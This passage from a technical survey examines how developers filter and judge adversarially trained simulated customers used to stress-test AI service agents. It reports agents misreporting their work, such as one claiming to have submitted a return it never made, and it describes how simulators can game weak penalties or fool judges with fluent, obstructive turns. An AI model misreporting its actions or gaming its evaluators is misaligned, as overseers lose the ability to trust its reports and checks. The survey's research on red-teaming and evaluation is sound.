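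The classifier's definition of gibberish covers random characters, word salad and sentences with grammatical errors. A customer writing in a second language could easily make such errors.

Later projects reused the same classifier. *RedTopic* (2025) adds its score to the rewards because the prompt-writing model may otherwise start producing meaningless text. *GenBreak* (2025), which tests image generators, needed a separate rule for symbols. After prolonged training, its prompt-writing model began misusing punctuation, which made its prompts more varied, and the classifier didn't flag the result as gibberish.

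Of the five training methods that *RedRFT* (2025) compares, three control gibberish in some way and two don't. All of this work concerns attack prompts, so it offers only indirect evidence about simulated customers. A customer's turn also has to fit the conversation, which a gibberish classifier doesn't check.

### Measuring drift from a reference model

Another approach compares the simulator's probabilities with those of a reference model at each point in the conversation. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

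D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

q(y) is the probability that the simulator assigns to y as the next token, and p(y) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is zero. If the simulator gives "09:00" a probability of 0.9 and "11:00" 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three open models playing τ-bench customers diverged from a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had the same customer goal. Divergence levelled off during the conversation, and reminding the simulator of its goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%.

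But low divergence didn't reliably indicate a better customer. With reminders, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest divergence of the three models and also the lowest rating from a language-model judge. The absolute values are also hard to interpret, because they average about 6 in one set of results and fall below 1 in another that includes two of the same models. Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.1 split text into different tokens, so comparing their probabilities requires a mapping between vocabularies.

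For a simulator under adversarial training, a copy of the model from before that training is a better reference because it uses the same tokens. Developers often multiply the simulator's divergence from this copy by a small weight and subtract the result from the reward. In Kuba and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of this kind prevented meaningless strings but not "adversarial nonsense". UserLM-2.0 was trained with a weight of 0.001, while MIMESIS-9B was trained without such a penalty.

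A small weight on the divergence penalty barely discourages turn D. Suppose the original model would write "$50" instead of "$120" 1% of the time, and the trained simulator always does. This adds ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, to the divergence. With a weight of 0.001, the simulator loses less than 0.005 in reward but gains 1 if the agent fails. A much larger weight would make the penalty exceed that gain, but it would also suppress harmless changes, such as digressions that reveal whether an agent loses track of a price limit.

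### How toxicity classifiers score a turn

A toxicity classifier gives each turn a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely people are to consider the turn abusive. Developers choose a threshold, and the filter flags turns that score above it. For example, they can score 1,000 valid turns and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that the filter flags 1% of them. They can then measure the filter's recall on abusive turns.

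A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. If 50 of the 1,000 valid turns come from angry customers and all ten false alarms are among them, the filter flags 20% of angry customers' valid turns. False alarms also add up over a conversation, as simulator faults do. At 1% per turn, about 8% of conversations with eight valid user turns would contain at least one false alarm, if errors are independent.

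Dialect can concentrate errors in the same way. These classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they can reproduce the labellers' sense of what is rude. "Bloody" in turn E is mild in Britain, but labellers elsewhere might mark it as abusive. Developers should measure the false-positive rate separately for each dialect their customers use. They should also test the classifier on whole conversations, because "Kill it" is harmless after "Shall I cancel the booking?" but sounds threatening on its own.

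Removing toxic text from training data leaves a simulator few angry users to imitate. UserLM-2.0, for example, was trained on the non-toxic part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A discriminator trained on the same data could treat swearing as evidence that a user is simulated.

### Should abuse be filtered at all?

Real people insult chatbots, and an agent that has dealt only with polite customers is poorly prepared for rude ones. *MIMESIS* used a language model to label difficult behaviour in 2,155 real conversations. The resulting list of 13 behaviours includes belittling or entitled pressure, and impatience that gives the agent no usable correction. *MIMESIS* then trained a simulator to reproduce these behaviours in customer-support conversations. Shim and colleagues' results also support keeping angry users, since their impatient customers exposed a real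 weakness in Llama-3.1-70B.

Filtering is most justified when abuse replaces the request. If the simulated user only sends turns like B, every attempt by the agent scores zero, and under GRPO the agent learns as little as it would from a refusal. Worse, if the agent gets any reward for ending a conversation early, it could learn to do so whenever a user swears.

Training a simulator to be difficult can produce such conversations by accident. *MIMESIS* scores four qualities from 0 to 1: whether the assigned behaviour appears (weight 2.0), whether it comes at a suitable moment (1.5), whether it sounds natural (1.0), and whether the user stays consistent with the task (0.5). A stream of insults that scored 1 on the first three and 0 on consistency could therefore still earn 4.5 out of 5. *MIMESIS* acknowledges that a high total doesn't guarantee that the user respects every constraint of the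 scenario.

A better filter would flag a turn only if it is toxic and also contains no task content. Task content here means anything the agent can act on:

- a detail from the hidden goal
- an answer to the agent's last question
- a choice between options
- a correction of something the agent got wrong

Turn E passes because it answers the agent's question, and turn B fails. Code can recognise dates, prices and booking numbers, but "No, the other one, you idiot" is harder to recognise as an answer, because the filter needs the agent's previous message to tell that the user is making a choice.

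A turn shouldn't fail just because it has no task content. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* found that 6.9% of real users' turns conveyed no part of their task. The filter will avoid flagging most of these if it flags only turns that are also toxic. To allow for a single outburst, it should flag the conversation only after, say, two toxic turns without task content in a row.

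An adversarial simulator could get around this by attaching "12 June" to every insult. Requiring new information in every turn would be too strict, because a third of real users' turns only repeat what they have already said. A reasonable compromise is to accept repeated details at first, but require new information or an answer to the agent's question if the abuse continues.

### What gets through

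The table gives the likely result for each of the traveller's five turns, taken on its own.

| Turn | Format and repetition rules | Perplexity | Toxicity alone | Toxicity without task content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: word salad | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| B: insults only | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| C: contradictory departure time | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D: impossible price | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
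| E: "bloody" and a booking number | Pass | May flag | May flag | Pass |

C and D pass every filter because nothing is wrong with their wording. If a simulator loses reward for garbled text and insults, training should push it towards turns like these, which are fluent and civil but still make the agent fail.

Polite obstruction can appear without adversarial training. In a retail task in *MIMESIS*, the customer is a private person who wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. A real participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave both. MIMESIS-9B, playing the same customer, kept refusing to identify itself, offered only the order number and eventually asked for a transfer to someone who would do things its way. Its messages were readable, varied and free of insults, and kept mentioning the lamp.

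Sharma and colleagues instruct their judge to penalise a related trick, in which users reveal details of their goal while avoiding realistic progress. Detecting this requires tracking what the agent asked and how the user responded, which none of these filters does.

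## Can a language-model judge recognise an incoherent or obstructive user?

Unlike a text filter, a language-model judge can compare the agent's questions with the customer's replies. Developers give it a transcript and written criteria, and it returns a verdict on each criterion, usually with a short reason.

### How developers set up a judge

Developers can run a judge on each turn, once per conversation, or both. Sharma and colleagues run one prompt on every user turn to record which required information the user has just supplied. They run a second prompt once per conversation to produce five pass-or-fail verdicts on the user's behaviour.

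*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) checks each user turn before it reaches the agent. A language model looks for eleven kinds of fault, and if it finds any, another call to the same model rewrites the message. In a test on 1,272 messages, the model rewrote 536, and a separate set of fixed rules found 41% fewer defects in the rewritten versions than in the originals. People who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewritten one in 63% of 120 pairs. Checking early keeps bad turns out of the conversation, but the checker can't use later turns that might make sense of a strange one.

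Most of these judges answer pass or fail. Small models struggle with finer scales. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* tested a 9-billion-parameter judge with ten sets of worked examples. With the best set, its ratings on a five-point scale were off by 1.2 points on average. When it only had to pick out the real conversation, it was right 71% of the time with the best set.

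The evidence in a judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared two ways of judging customer-service agents. One judge was given the task and the agent's tool calls, and 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. The other was given only the messages and rated how the conversation felt. Its ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. The judges also used different criteria, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference in their results.

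A judge of users needs the whole conversation history to catch contradictions like the one in turn C. A conversation with eight user turns has 28 pairs of turns that could conflict.

A judge, like a human reader, needs the hidden goal to recognise a scripted change of mind. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks to return a broken office chair and then, following the hidden goal, decides to exchange it. Sharma and colleagues ask the judge whether the user is "genuinely trying to satisfy the assigned task goal", but their behaviour prompt contains only the dialogue.

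Their information check does use the hidden goal. It should catch turn D if the $120 limit is on the list, because the traveller never states it. But if a traveller first says $120 and later claims the budget has shrunk to $50, they have supplied every item, and a judge could accept the new limit as a change of mind.

### How StressSim searches for difficult users

Sharma and colleagues call their system StressSim. Its simulated user has three parts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano:

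- A tracker splits the hidden goal into sub-goals and records progress on each.
- A planner decides what the user should do next, including what to reveal, what tone to take and whether to make a deliberate mistake.
- A generator turns the plan into a message without seeing the rest of the conversation.

The search changes only the planner's instructions, and it runs separately for each task:

1. A language model writes several variants of a starting instruction.
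2. Each variant plays one conversation with the agent and receives a score.
3. The language model rewrites the best valid variants, using their scores, the sub-goals the agent failed and excerpts from the dialogue.
4. The new variants play one conversation each, and the highest scorers among old and new survive.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for four rounds, with 20 conversations per task in total. The instructions can't contain facts from the task, so the search has to find tactics such as withholding a detail until the agent asks twice.

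A conversation counts as valid only if it passes all six of these tests:

- **Natural:** the user sounds like a plausible customer.
- **Self-consistent:** the user doesn't contradict earlier constraints or intentions.
- **Progressive:** the user doesn't deliberately block progress once the agent has reasonably clarified things.
- **Non-repetitive:** the user doesn't keep making the same request or complaint.
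- **Goal-seeking:** the user is really trying to complete the task.
- **Information coverage:** the user states or confirms every required item before the agent supplies it.

### The penalty for invalid conversations

Each conversation receives this score:

R = −(1/m) × Σ Sⱼ − β × (1 − C)

m is the number of sub-tasks, Sⱼ is 1 if the agent completes sub-task j and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 otherwise. β is the validity penalty, which Sharma and colleagues set to 5. If the agent completes one of four sub-tasks in a valid conversation, the score is −0.25. If the agent completes no sub-tasks and the judge rejects the conversation, the score is −5. Turn D therefore no longer improves the score, provided the judge flags it.

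Sharma and colleagues also tried other penalties on MultiWOZ, a set of tasks about booking restaurants, hotels and trains around Cambridge. The agent was Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI. With β = 10, 98% of conversations were valid at the first attempt, compared with 90% with β = 2, where the agent also did worse. The paper describes this as a small trade-off between validity and difficulty.

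That interpretation is doubtful. The first part of the score always lies between −1 and 0, so any penalty β above 1 ranks every valid conversation ahead of every invalid one. The published algorithm plays one conversation per variant and keeps the highest scores, so penalties of 2, 5 and 10 give the same ranking. The penalty could still affect the search through the scores given to the rewriting model. But the difference is only 49 valid first attempts out of 50 versus 45 out of 50, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

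The size of β matters much more when developers average the score over many conversations, as reinforcement learning in effect does. Suppose one tactic is always valid and the agent completes 60% of sub-tasks against it, for an average score of −0.6. Another tactic is invalid 10% of the time and the agent completes only 20% of sub-tasks against it, for an average of −0.2 − 0.1β. The second tactic scores higher whenever β is below 4.

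### What the search found

Sharma and colleagues tested the winning instructions on 50 tasks per benchmark. They discarded invalid conversations and retried until they had five valid ones per task. Their strictest measure is the chance that the agent succeeds in four out of four attempts. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five conversations, 0.2 if it succeeds in four, and 0 if it succeeds in fewer.

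| Benchmark | Agent | Four out of four, ordinary user | Four out of four, StressSim | StressSim valid at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 17% | 96% |
| MultiWOZ | Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 38% | 94% |
| MultiWOZ | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92% | 62% | 100% |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-5.4 nano | 8% | 0% | 90% |
| τ-bench retail | Kimi K2.6 | 32% | 0% | 92% |
| τ-bench retail | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 10% | 100% |
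| τ-bench airline | GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| τ-bench airline | Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 7% | 94% |
| τ-bench airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 8% | 92% |

The differences in single-attempt success are smaller. Kimi K2.6 fell from 55% to 27% on retail tasks, but GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 10% on airline tasks with both users.

The search also missed stronger tactics. Shim and colleagues' hand-written user, who asks for unavailable services, cut Gemini's four-out-of-four rate on MultiWOZ to 16%. The rate was 62% with StressSim. The judge accepted 98% of the hand-written user's first attempts, so obviously invalid conversations don't explain the difference.

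The most common tactic overall was staged disclosure, where the user holds back a constraint, identifier or later goal until a certain point. It appeared in 48% of the winning instructions for MultiWOZ and 34% of those for τ-bench. Half of the MultiWOZ instructions had the user refer back to something said earlier instead of repeating it. On τ-bench, users dealt with several items at once (18%) or wavered just before confirming (14%).

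The tactics that worked depended on the agent. Instructions optimised against GPT-5.4 nano or Gemini had no measurable effect on the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, but a search run directly against Sol cut the share of retail tasks it completed in all four attempts from 30% to 11%.

The published transcripts include some borderline cases. In one, the agent, GPT-5.4 nano, books a restaurant for Sunday. The customer then wants a train, but writes only "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. A human could misread that message too, but a careful agent would ask before changing a confirmed booking, so the turn is probably difficult but valid.

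In another conversation, Kimi K2.6 tells a customer that it has submitted a return, but it never calls the tool to do so. The customer then spends four turns asking about the return label, although the agent has already explained that it will come by email. A strict reader could reject this conversation as repetitive, but that would discard evidence of a real weakness, because the agent made its false claim before the repetition began. Judges should report which user turn was faulty, so that developers can check whether it came before the agent's mistake.

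The chair conversation is harder to assess. The customer asks to exchange the broken chair "for the same item", but later chooses a different model from the agent's list. The agent confirms the new model and then submits an exchange of the old chair for itself. Sharma and colleagues count this as the agent's error, and the agent did misreport what it had done. But if the hidden goal was an exchange for the same item, the customer departed from it.

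### How well the judge agreed with people

The two annotators who labelled 100 conversations for Sharma and colleagues also gave separate verdicts on each criterion. The published precision and recall imply how many conversations the judge flagged and how many of those each annotator confirmed.

| Criterion | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by annotator 1 | Confirmed by annotator 2 | Kappa with annotators 1 and 2 |
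|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 19 | 14 | 19 | 0.73, 0.97 |
| Self-consistent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.85, 1.00 |
| Progressive | 25 | 23 | 25 | 0.92, 0.95 |
| Non-repetitive | 20 | 19 | 20 | 0.91, 1.00 |
| Goal-seeking | 29 | 26 | 28 | 0.79, 0.93 |
| Information coverage | 13 | 3 | 8 | 0.34, 0.74 |
| Final verdict | 49 | 38 | 44 | 0.68, 0.84 |

The judge agreed well with both annotators on obstructive behaviour. The near-perfect kappas for self-consistency are much weaker evidence because the judge found only three contradictions, so they give little indication of how often it would catch turn C.

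The judge was weakest on information coverage. It caught every omission that the annotators found, but most of its other flags on this criterion were false alarms. The annotators also disagreed (kappa 0.53), so the criterion may be unclear. The prompt requires the user to mention an item before the agent does, but also gives credit if the user confirms something the agent introduced. If the agent asks "Economy again?" and the traveller answers "Yes", the answer fails the first rule but satisfies the second.

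Sharma and colleagues consider false alarms safer than missed invalid conversations, since a false alarm only leads to a retry. The sample makes misses look rarer than they would be in practice, because the judge had rejected about half of the sampled conversations, whereas it accepts about 95% of StressSim's first attempts.

Annotator 1 rejected 5 of the 51 conversations the judge had passed. If the same rates hold among StressSim's first attempts, the judge misses invalid conversations amounting to about 9.3% of the total (95% × 5/51) and catches invalid conversations amounting to 3.9% (5% × 38/49). Recall is then 3.9 / (9.3 + 3.9), or about 29%, compared with 88% in the balanced sample. By annotator 2's labels, recall drops from 94% to about 45%. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five missed conversations for annotator 1 and three for annotator 2.

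If up to a tenth of the accepted conversations are invalid, the single-attempt results mostly hold, because a tenth is too few to account for a fall from 55% to 27%. The four-out-of-four results are affected more, since an agent that handled every valid conversation perfectly but failed the invalid tenth would score only 0.9⁴, or 66%.

The same judge both guided the search and scored its results. Because the search favours conversations the judge accepts, it can select ones the judge wrongly accepts, and measured validity would still be high. A second judge not used in the search would give a more independent figure.

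StressSim also tested its judge much less severely than training would. The search lasted four rounds, and the model rewriting the instructions was given the validity rules and told to follow them. Reinforcement learning can update a simulator's weights thousands of times, reinforcing any behaviour the judge accepts. StressSim's results show that a judge can help keep a short prompt search mostly valid, but not that it would withstand adversarial training.

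### Twelve criteria instead of six

In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator designed to follow its hidden goal faithfully, and wrote a more detailed rubric to measure whether it did. Their judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, receives the transcript and the hidden goal and checks for twelve possible faults in four groups.

| Group | Faults | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
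| Faithfulness | Inventing facts; mixing up orders or items; confirming something without a basis; pretending not to know something | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Policy | Revealing or accepting something the instructions forbid; mishandling an "if this, then that" instruction | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Goal | Misunderstanding the goal; ending too early; leaving part of the goal undone | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Format | Omitting the signal that ends the conversation; speaking as the agent or mixing in commands; stalling through repetition | 0.84 to 0.97 |

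A conversation passes a group only if it has none of the group's faults. The Composite Behavioral Score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates over many conversations:

score = 4 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄)

Suppose a simulator passes three groups in 95% of conversations and the fourth in 35%. The ordinary average is 80%, but the harmonic mean is 4 / (3/0.95 + 1/0.35), or 66.5%. Using the harmonic mean prevents a simulator from making up for constant rule-breaking with perfect formatting.

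Access to the hidden goal lets the judge catch errors that don't show up in the final database. In one hotel task, the simulated customer should ask for expensive hotels first and use price only to choose among them. Instead, it immediately takes the cheaper of two hotels. The booking happens to be correct, so the agent gets full marks, but the judge fails the customer for skipping a step.

Turns C and D should also fail, since both depart from the hidden goal. But the rubric has no criterion for abuse, so turn B would fail only if the judge treated it as stalling or refusing to cooperate. Leaving out that criterion is reasonable for a simulator built to follow its instructions, but a rubric for an adversarial simulator would need it.

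Five of the paper's authors labelled 90 conversations to test the judge. Agreement was measured with Gwet's AC1, which resembles kappa but works better when almost all labels are the same. Overall agreement was 0.81. It was lowest for "if this, then that" instructions (0.50), where the experts also had low agreement with each other (0.46).

The judge is least dependable on forbidden disclosures and concessions, which are among the verdicts that affect the score most. The experts agreed with one another on these (0.83), but the judge agreed much less with the experts (0.60). These disclosures and concessions are also the most common fault, present in about 45% of retail conversations with an ordinary prompted simulator and 22% with ARGUS.

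The ranking of simulators seems more reliable than the individual verdicts. Zheng and colleagues repeated the retail evaluation with a DeepSeek model as judge, and it agreed with the Qwen judge on 92% of the pairwise comparisons between simulators built on the same model. All the simulators in that test were Qwen models, so the test can't show whether the Qwen judge favours Qwen simulators over those from other model families.

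### Judging every step in training

During training, Zheng and colleagues use another judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to grade the simulator. ARGUS first updates a list of the customer's outstanding tasks and then writes a message, and the judge checks whether each step is logical, sticks to the facts and follows instructions. Under its prompt for the first step, the judge may mark a check as failed only when it can quote the faulty text and identify the source that the text contradicts, and it may not accept the simulator's own reasoning as evidence.

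Zheng and colleagues first train the simulator to imitate example conversations, using only the steps that the judge scored perfectly. They then train it by reinforcement learning, with the harmonic mean of a step's scores on the three qualities as the reward. The score for each quality is the share of its checks that the step passes.

This reward penalises errors less than the Composite Behavioral Score does. Suppose the simulator changes the traveller's $120 limit to $50 when it updates its list. If this fails one of three faithfulness checks and nothing else, the reward is 3 / (1 + 3/2 + 1), or 0.86. If the simulator also earned a point for every agent failure, it would gain more than the 0.14 it lost whenever the change made the agent fail. An adversarial simulator needs the all-or-nothing rule, or a much larger penalty.

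On retail tasks, a small ARGUS simulator trained to imitate every step from successful conversations scored 81.9%. Filtering the steps raised this to 83.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 85.8%. But reinforcement learning also made the simulator more likely to end conversations too early. The version trained this way had a pass rate of 74.9% on the goal group, compared with 80.1% for the best version trained by imitation alone. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it learned to stop before it could make another mistake. An adversarial simulator would have a stronger incentive to do this, because ending early can also make the agent fail.

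### Where judges tend to go wrong

Judges often accept bad work. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this "agreeableness bias": models recognise good answers reliably but miss many bad ones. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Both papers cover judges of assistants or agents. Sharma and colleagues' judge of users made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances in the balanced sample, so judges aren't always lenient. The criteria and the examples in the prompt probably affect how lenient a judge is.

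Judges also detect some faults much less reliably than others. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared OpenAI's o4-mini with five human annotators on 1,080 turns. The model's counts correlated with the annotators' counts for every kind of uncollaborative behaviour, and for repetition and misunderstanding, but only weakly for three other kinds of inconsistency. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which simulates programmers asking for help, found a similar pattern: its judge agreed with people fairly well on whether the user sounded natural (kappa 0.70) and less well on whether the whole dialogue was coherent (0.51). A judge is therefore more likely to detect an uncooperative user than a polite one who contradicts something said ten turns earlier.

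A judge can also favour long texts over short ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how far innocuous padding swayed several judges. The bias was about four times as large in a small Qwen3 model as in the stronger MiniMax models, which also showed some. *TRACER* (2026) reports that real customer-service users tend to be terse and reveal information gradually, so a judge with the same bias would mark down realistic simulated users. A simulator trained with such a judge could learn to write more than any customer would.

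Criteria written for users can help a judge favour real messages over imitations. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) asked a judge to rate how closely each message resembled a real user's style. Across 998 pairs, real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 and imitations 2.94. Developers can state in the judge's prompt that short answers are acceptable, then run the judge on real conversations to count how many it wrongly rejects.

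The third common problem is a judge that has the same weaknesses as the simulator. Bodhwani and colleagues found that judges rated agents from their own model family 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale. There is less evidence about simulated users. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a Gemini judge scored how well users matched their assigned persona, giving prompted simulators 0.96 and real people 0.89. With a GPT-5.6 judge, the gap was only 0.03. Some of Gemini's larger gap could come from a preference for its own model family, but both judges rated the simulators above the people they were supposed to imitate.

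*Claw-Eval* (2026) found no consistent advantage for agents when the simulated user and judge came from their own model family. It replaced Claude with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles. GPT-5.4's performance as the agent fell less than its rivals' when its own family filled these roles, but Gemini's fell more. Because both roles changed together, the experiment can't separate the effect of a biased judge from that of a more demanding user.

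Adding more judges helps less when their votes are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of judges built on the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95)). Judges from different companies should differ more, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 models that large, accurate models make similar mistakes even across providers. If one judge finds turn D reasonable, the others may well agree, so a lookup in the airline's list of flights is a better check than another judge.

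## Is the simulated user still pursuing its hidden goal?

A judge that knows the hidden goal can see what the agent can't, such as the traveller's real price limit in turn D. But if it reads the goal and the whole transcript in one pass, it has to weigh everything at once. A more systematic method splits the goal into parts and tracks each one as the conversation goes on. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this User Goal State Tracking.

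### How to track a goal

Their method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the goal into separate parts: tasks to get done, requirements attached to a task, preferences, facts about the user, and rules for how the user behaves.
2. Each part gets a starting status. Tasks and requirements start as incomplete. Facts and behaviour rules start as aligned, because the user hasn't contradicted them yet. Preferences start as misaligned until the user expresses them.
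3. After every exchange, a judge updates each part separately. A task becomes complete when the user achieves it. It becomes attempted if the user tried properly but something outside the user's control got in the way, such as a mistake by the agent. A fact or rule that the user contradicts stays misaligned for the rest of the conversation.
4. The final statuses show what the user achieved, left undone or contradicted.

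When the simulated user is adversarial, the judge should also add to the record any claim or demand that has no basis in the goal, since the user may have invented it, and compare later turns with it. The judge should also flag an early ending if the user leaves while the agent could still have finished a task.

Updating the record after every exchange shows where a user first went wrong. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual review of τ-bench conversations in which GPT-4o played the customer. The customer typically departed from its instructions in the later stages, so a check that reads only the opening turns would miss most of these departures.

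Checking every part of the goal after every exchange takes many judge calls, such as 100 for a goal with ten parts and a conversation with ten exchanges. Because a contradicted part stays misaligned, every false alarm is also permanent. Judging the offending turn a second time before marking the part misaligned would remove some of these errors.

### Turns C and D on the record

The traveller's goal has one task and three requirements. The table shows what the record should contain immediately after each turn.

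| Part of the goal | After turn C | After turn D |
|---|---|---|
| Move the booking to 12 June | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Fly in economy | No change | No change |
| Leave after 11:00 | Contradicted | Stated correctly |
| Pay at most $120 extra | No change | In doubt |

Turn C is easy to judge because "before 09:00" contradicts "after 11:00". The judge doesn't need the traveller's earlier turns, since it compares each turn with four parts of the goal. A conversation with 20 user turns therefore requires 80 comparisons, while checking every pair of turns would require 190.

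Turn D is harder to judge. A limit of $50 is within the real limit of $120, so a judge that only checks whether the demand exceeds the real limit will pass it. The demand could also be a harmless opening bid. The evidence comes one turn later, when the agent offers the 13:40 for $95 and the traveller declines. That flight meets every condition in the goal, so the refusal contradicts the goal. Whenever the user rejects an offer, the judge should check whether the offer satisfied the whole goal.

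Under the original rules, a judge could mark the task as "attempted" after turn D, because the traveller asked for a flight and the airline had none at that price. Mehri and colleagues score "attempted" as a success for the traveller. Developers can prevent this by allowing "attempted" only when the user's demands at that point matched the goal.

None of this requires the list of flights, but the agent does have to make a suitable offer. If the agent only says that nothing is available for $50 and the traveller leaves, the judge has no refusal to examine. The judge has to flag the false limit instead, because the traveller never withdrew it.

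### Has the user told the agent enough?

A simulated user can also fail to pursue its goal by leaving out information the agent needs. Information coverage measures these omissions. Developers list the needed items, and a judge marks which ones the user has conveyed.

Sharma and colleagues count a conversation as valid only if the simulated user conveys every item. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* accepts a conversation if the simulated user conveys at least 80% of the items. UserLM-2.0 conveyed 88% of items on average, the most of any simulator tested there.

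The 80% threshold allows omissions only in goals with five or more items. A user with four items must convey all of them, since three out of four is only 75%. But suppose the traveller's five items are the booking number, date, cabin, departure time and price limit. A traveller who never mentions the price limit still passes with exactly 80%, and an agent that then books the 17:20 for $150 in good faith scores 0. For adversarial users, every item that affects the correct final state should be compulsory.

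Coverage also has the opposite weakness, because a user who recites the whole goal in the first message scores 100%, even if this is unnatural and leaves the agent little to find out. A coverage check therefore needs to be paired with a rule about timing, and developers need to know how often simulators break each one.

### How simulators lose the goal

Mehri and colleagues first looked for faults by hand in about 50 conversations (their paper gives both 50 and 52) with two small open models playing the user. The shares below are percentages of the faults they found, not of the conversations.

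| Fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | Told to return one item and exchange another, the user asks to return both |
| Contradiction | 23% | Told that it doesn't have its card details, the user makes some up |
| Wrongful ending | 21% | The user leaves before the agent has replied, or never ends the conversation |
| Poor use of the available turns | 12% | The user runs out of turns before booking every flight |
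| Wrong priorities | 11% | The user gets stuck on an unachievable request and neglects the rest |

Confusion and contradiction put something false into the dialogue. The other faults, 44% of the total, can occur even when every sentence is true to the goal, in which case they show up only as parts of the goal left incomplete at the end. This is a good reason to keep a record of the whole goal as well as check each turn for errors.

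They then automatically tracked the goals of five open models acting as users. Most simulators pursued their tasks reliably but broke rules about how to behave. On retail tasks, Llama-3.3-70B completed or properly attempted 99.6% of its tasks but followed only 46.1% of its behaviour rules.

Splitting the goal into parts seems to be easier than updating the status of each part. Mehri and colleagues compared GPT-4o's lists for 30 goals with their own and found that 98% of its entries were correct and that it had missed about 4% of the parts. When ten annotators tracked 30 conversations by hand, their final statuses matched the judge's 85.7% of the time. Agreement was lowest for behaviour rules, at 72.7%.

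These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement. If the judge and the annotators each picked 95% of tasks at random and marked them successful, they would still agree on about 90% of tasks. The observed 91.1% agreement is therefore little evidence that the judge can spot the rare user who abandons a task.

### Checking a goal against a script

In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) score how well simulated users follow their goals without using a judge. They wrote 500 long travel goals, each a series of tasks with options to try in a fixed order. A typical user asks for a hotel on Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, until a room is available. It then asks for trains that day, starting with the earliest, and switches to a taxi if every train is full.

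A script that the simulated user can't see determines which requests succeed. For a given script, only one sequence of requests follows the goal. The assistant turns each request into a tool call, and a program compares these calls with the expected sequence. The user passes only if every call matches, in order, with the right details and nothing extra.

This test is exact, but it relies on the assistant hardly ever making mistakes. A language-model judge scored the details of the assistant's tool calls as 99.67% accurate. When developers test an unreliable agent, either the agent or the simulated user could have caused a wrong call, and the developers have to check the user's messages to find out which.

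When Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played the user with an ordinary prompt, 137 of the 500 conversations failed. Teja and colleagues reduced this to 34 with a prompt called ReUST, which makes the simulator write a short private record before each message. The record lists the current task, the details that must not change, the options tried and remaining, the result of the last request, and what to do next.

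Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 304 faults in the failed conversations that used the ordinary prompt. Half of these (152) were goal drift, which means the simulated user skipped an option, switched to a fallback too soon or did tasks in the wrong order. With ReUST, it found 22 cases of drift. Another 136 of the original faults were early endings, which appeared in nearly every failed conversation, perhaps because a user who goes wrong rarely finishes the series. Excluding early endings, drift accounts for 152 of 168 faults. No human checked these labels, but the count of failed conversations doesn't depend on them.

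An incomplete record can be worse than none. In one version, the simulator listed the options it had tried and those that remained, but not whether the last request had succeeded. It completed 35.0% of the goals, compared with 72.6% with no record. In 252 of the 500 conversations, it booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other cars on its list. A judge that tracks the user's goal also has to read the agent's replies, because a request can become wrong once an earlier one has succeeded.

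Repeating the goal isn't a reliable substitute. In this experiment, a reminder at every turn lowered the success rate to 64.2%, but in Mehri and colleagues' work, reminders raised the average score in 9 of 15 comparisons. Record-keeping also needs a capable model. Qwen3-32B followed 25.2% of the goals with the ordinary prompt and 16.8% with ReUST.

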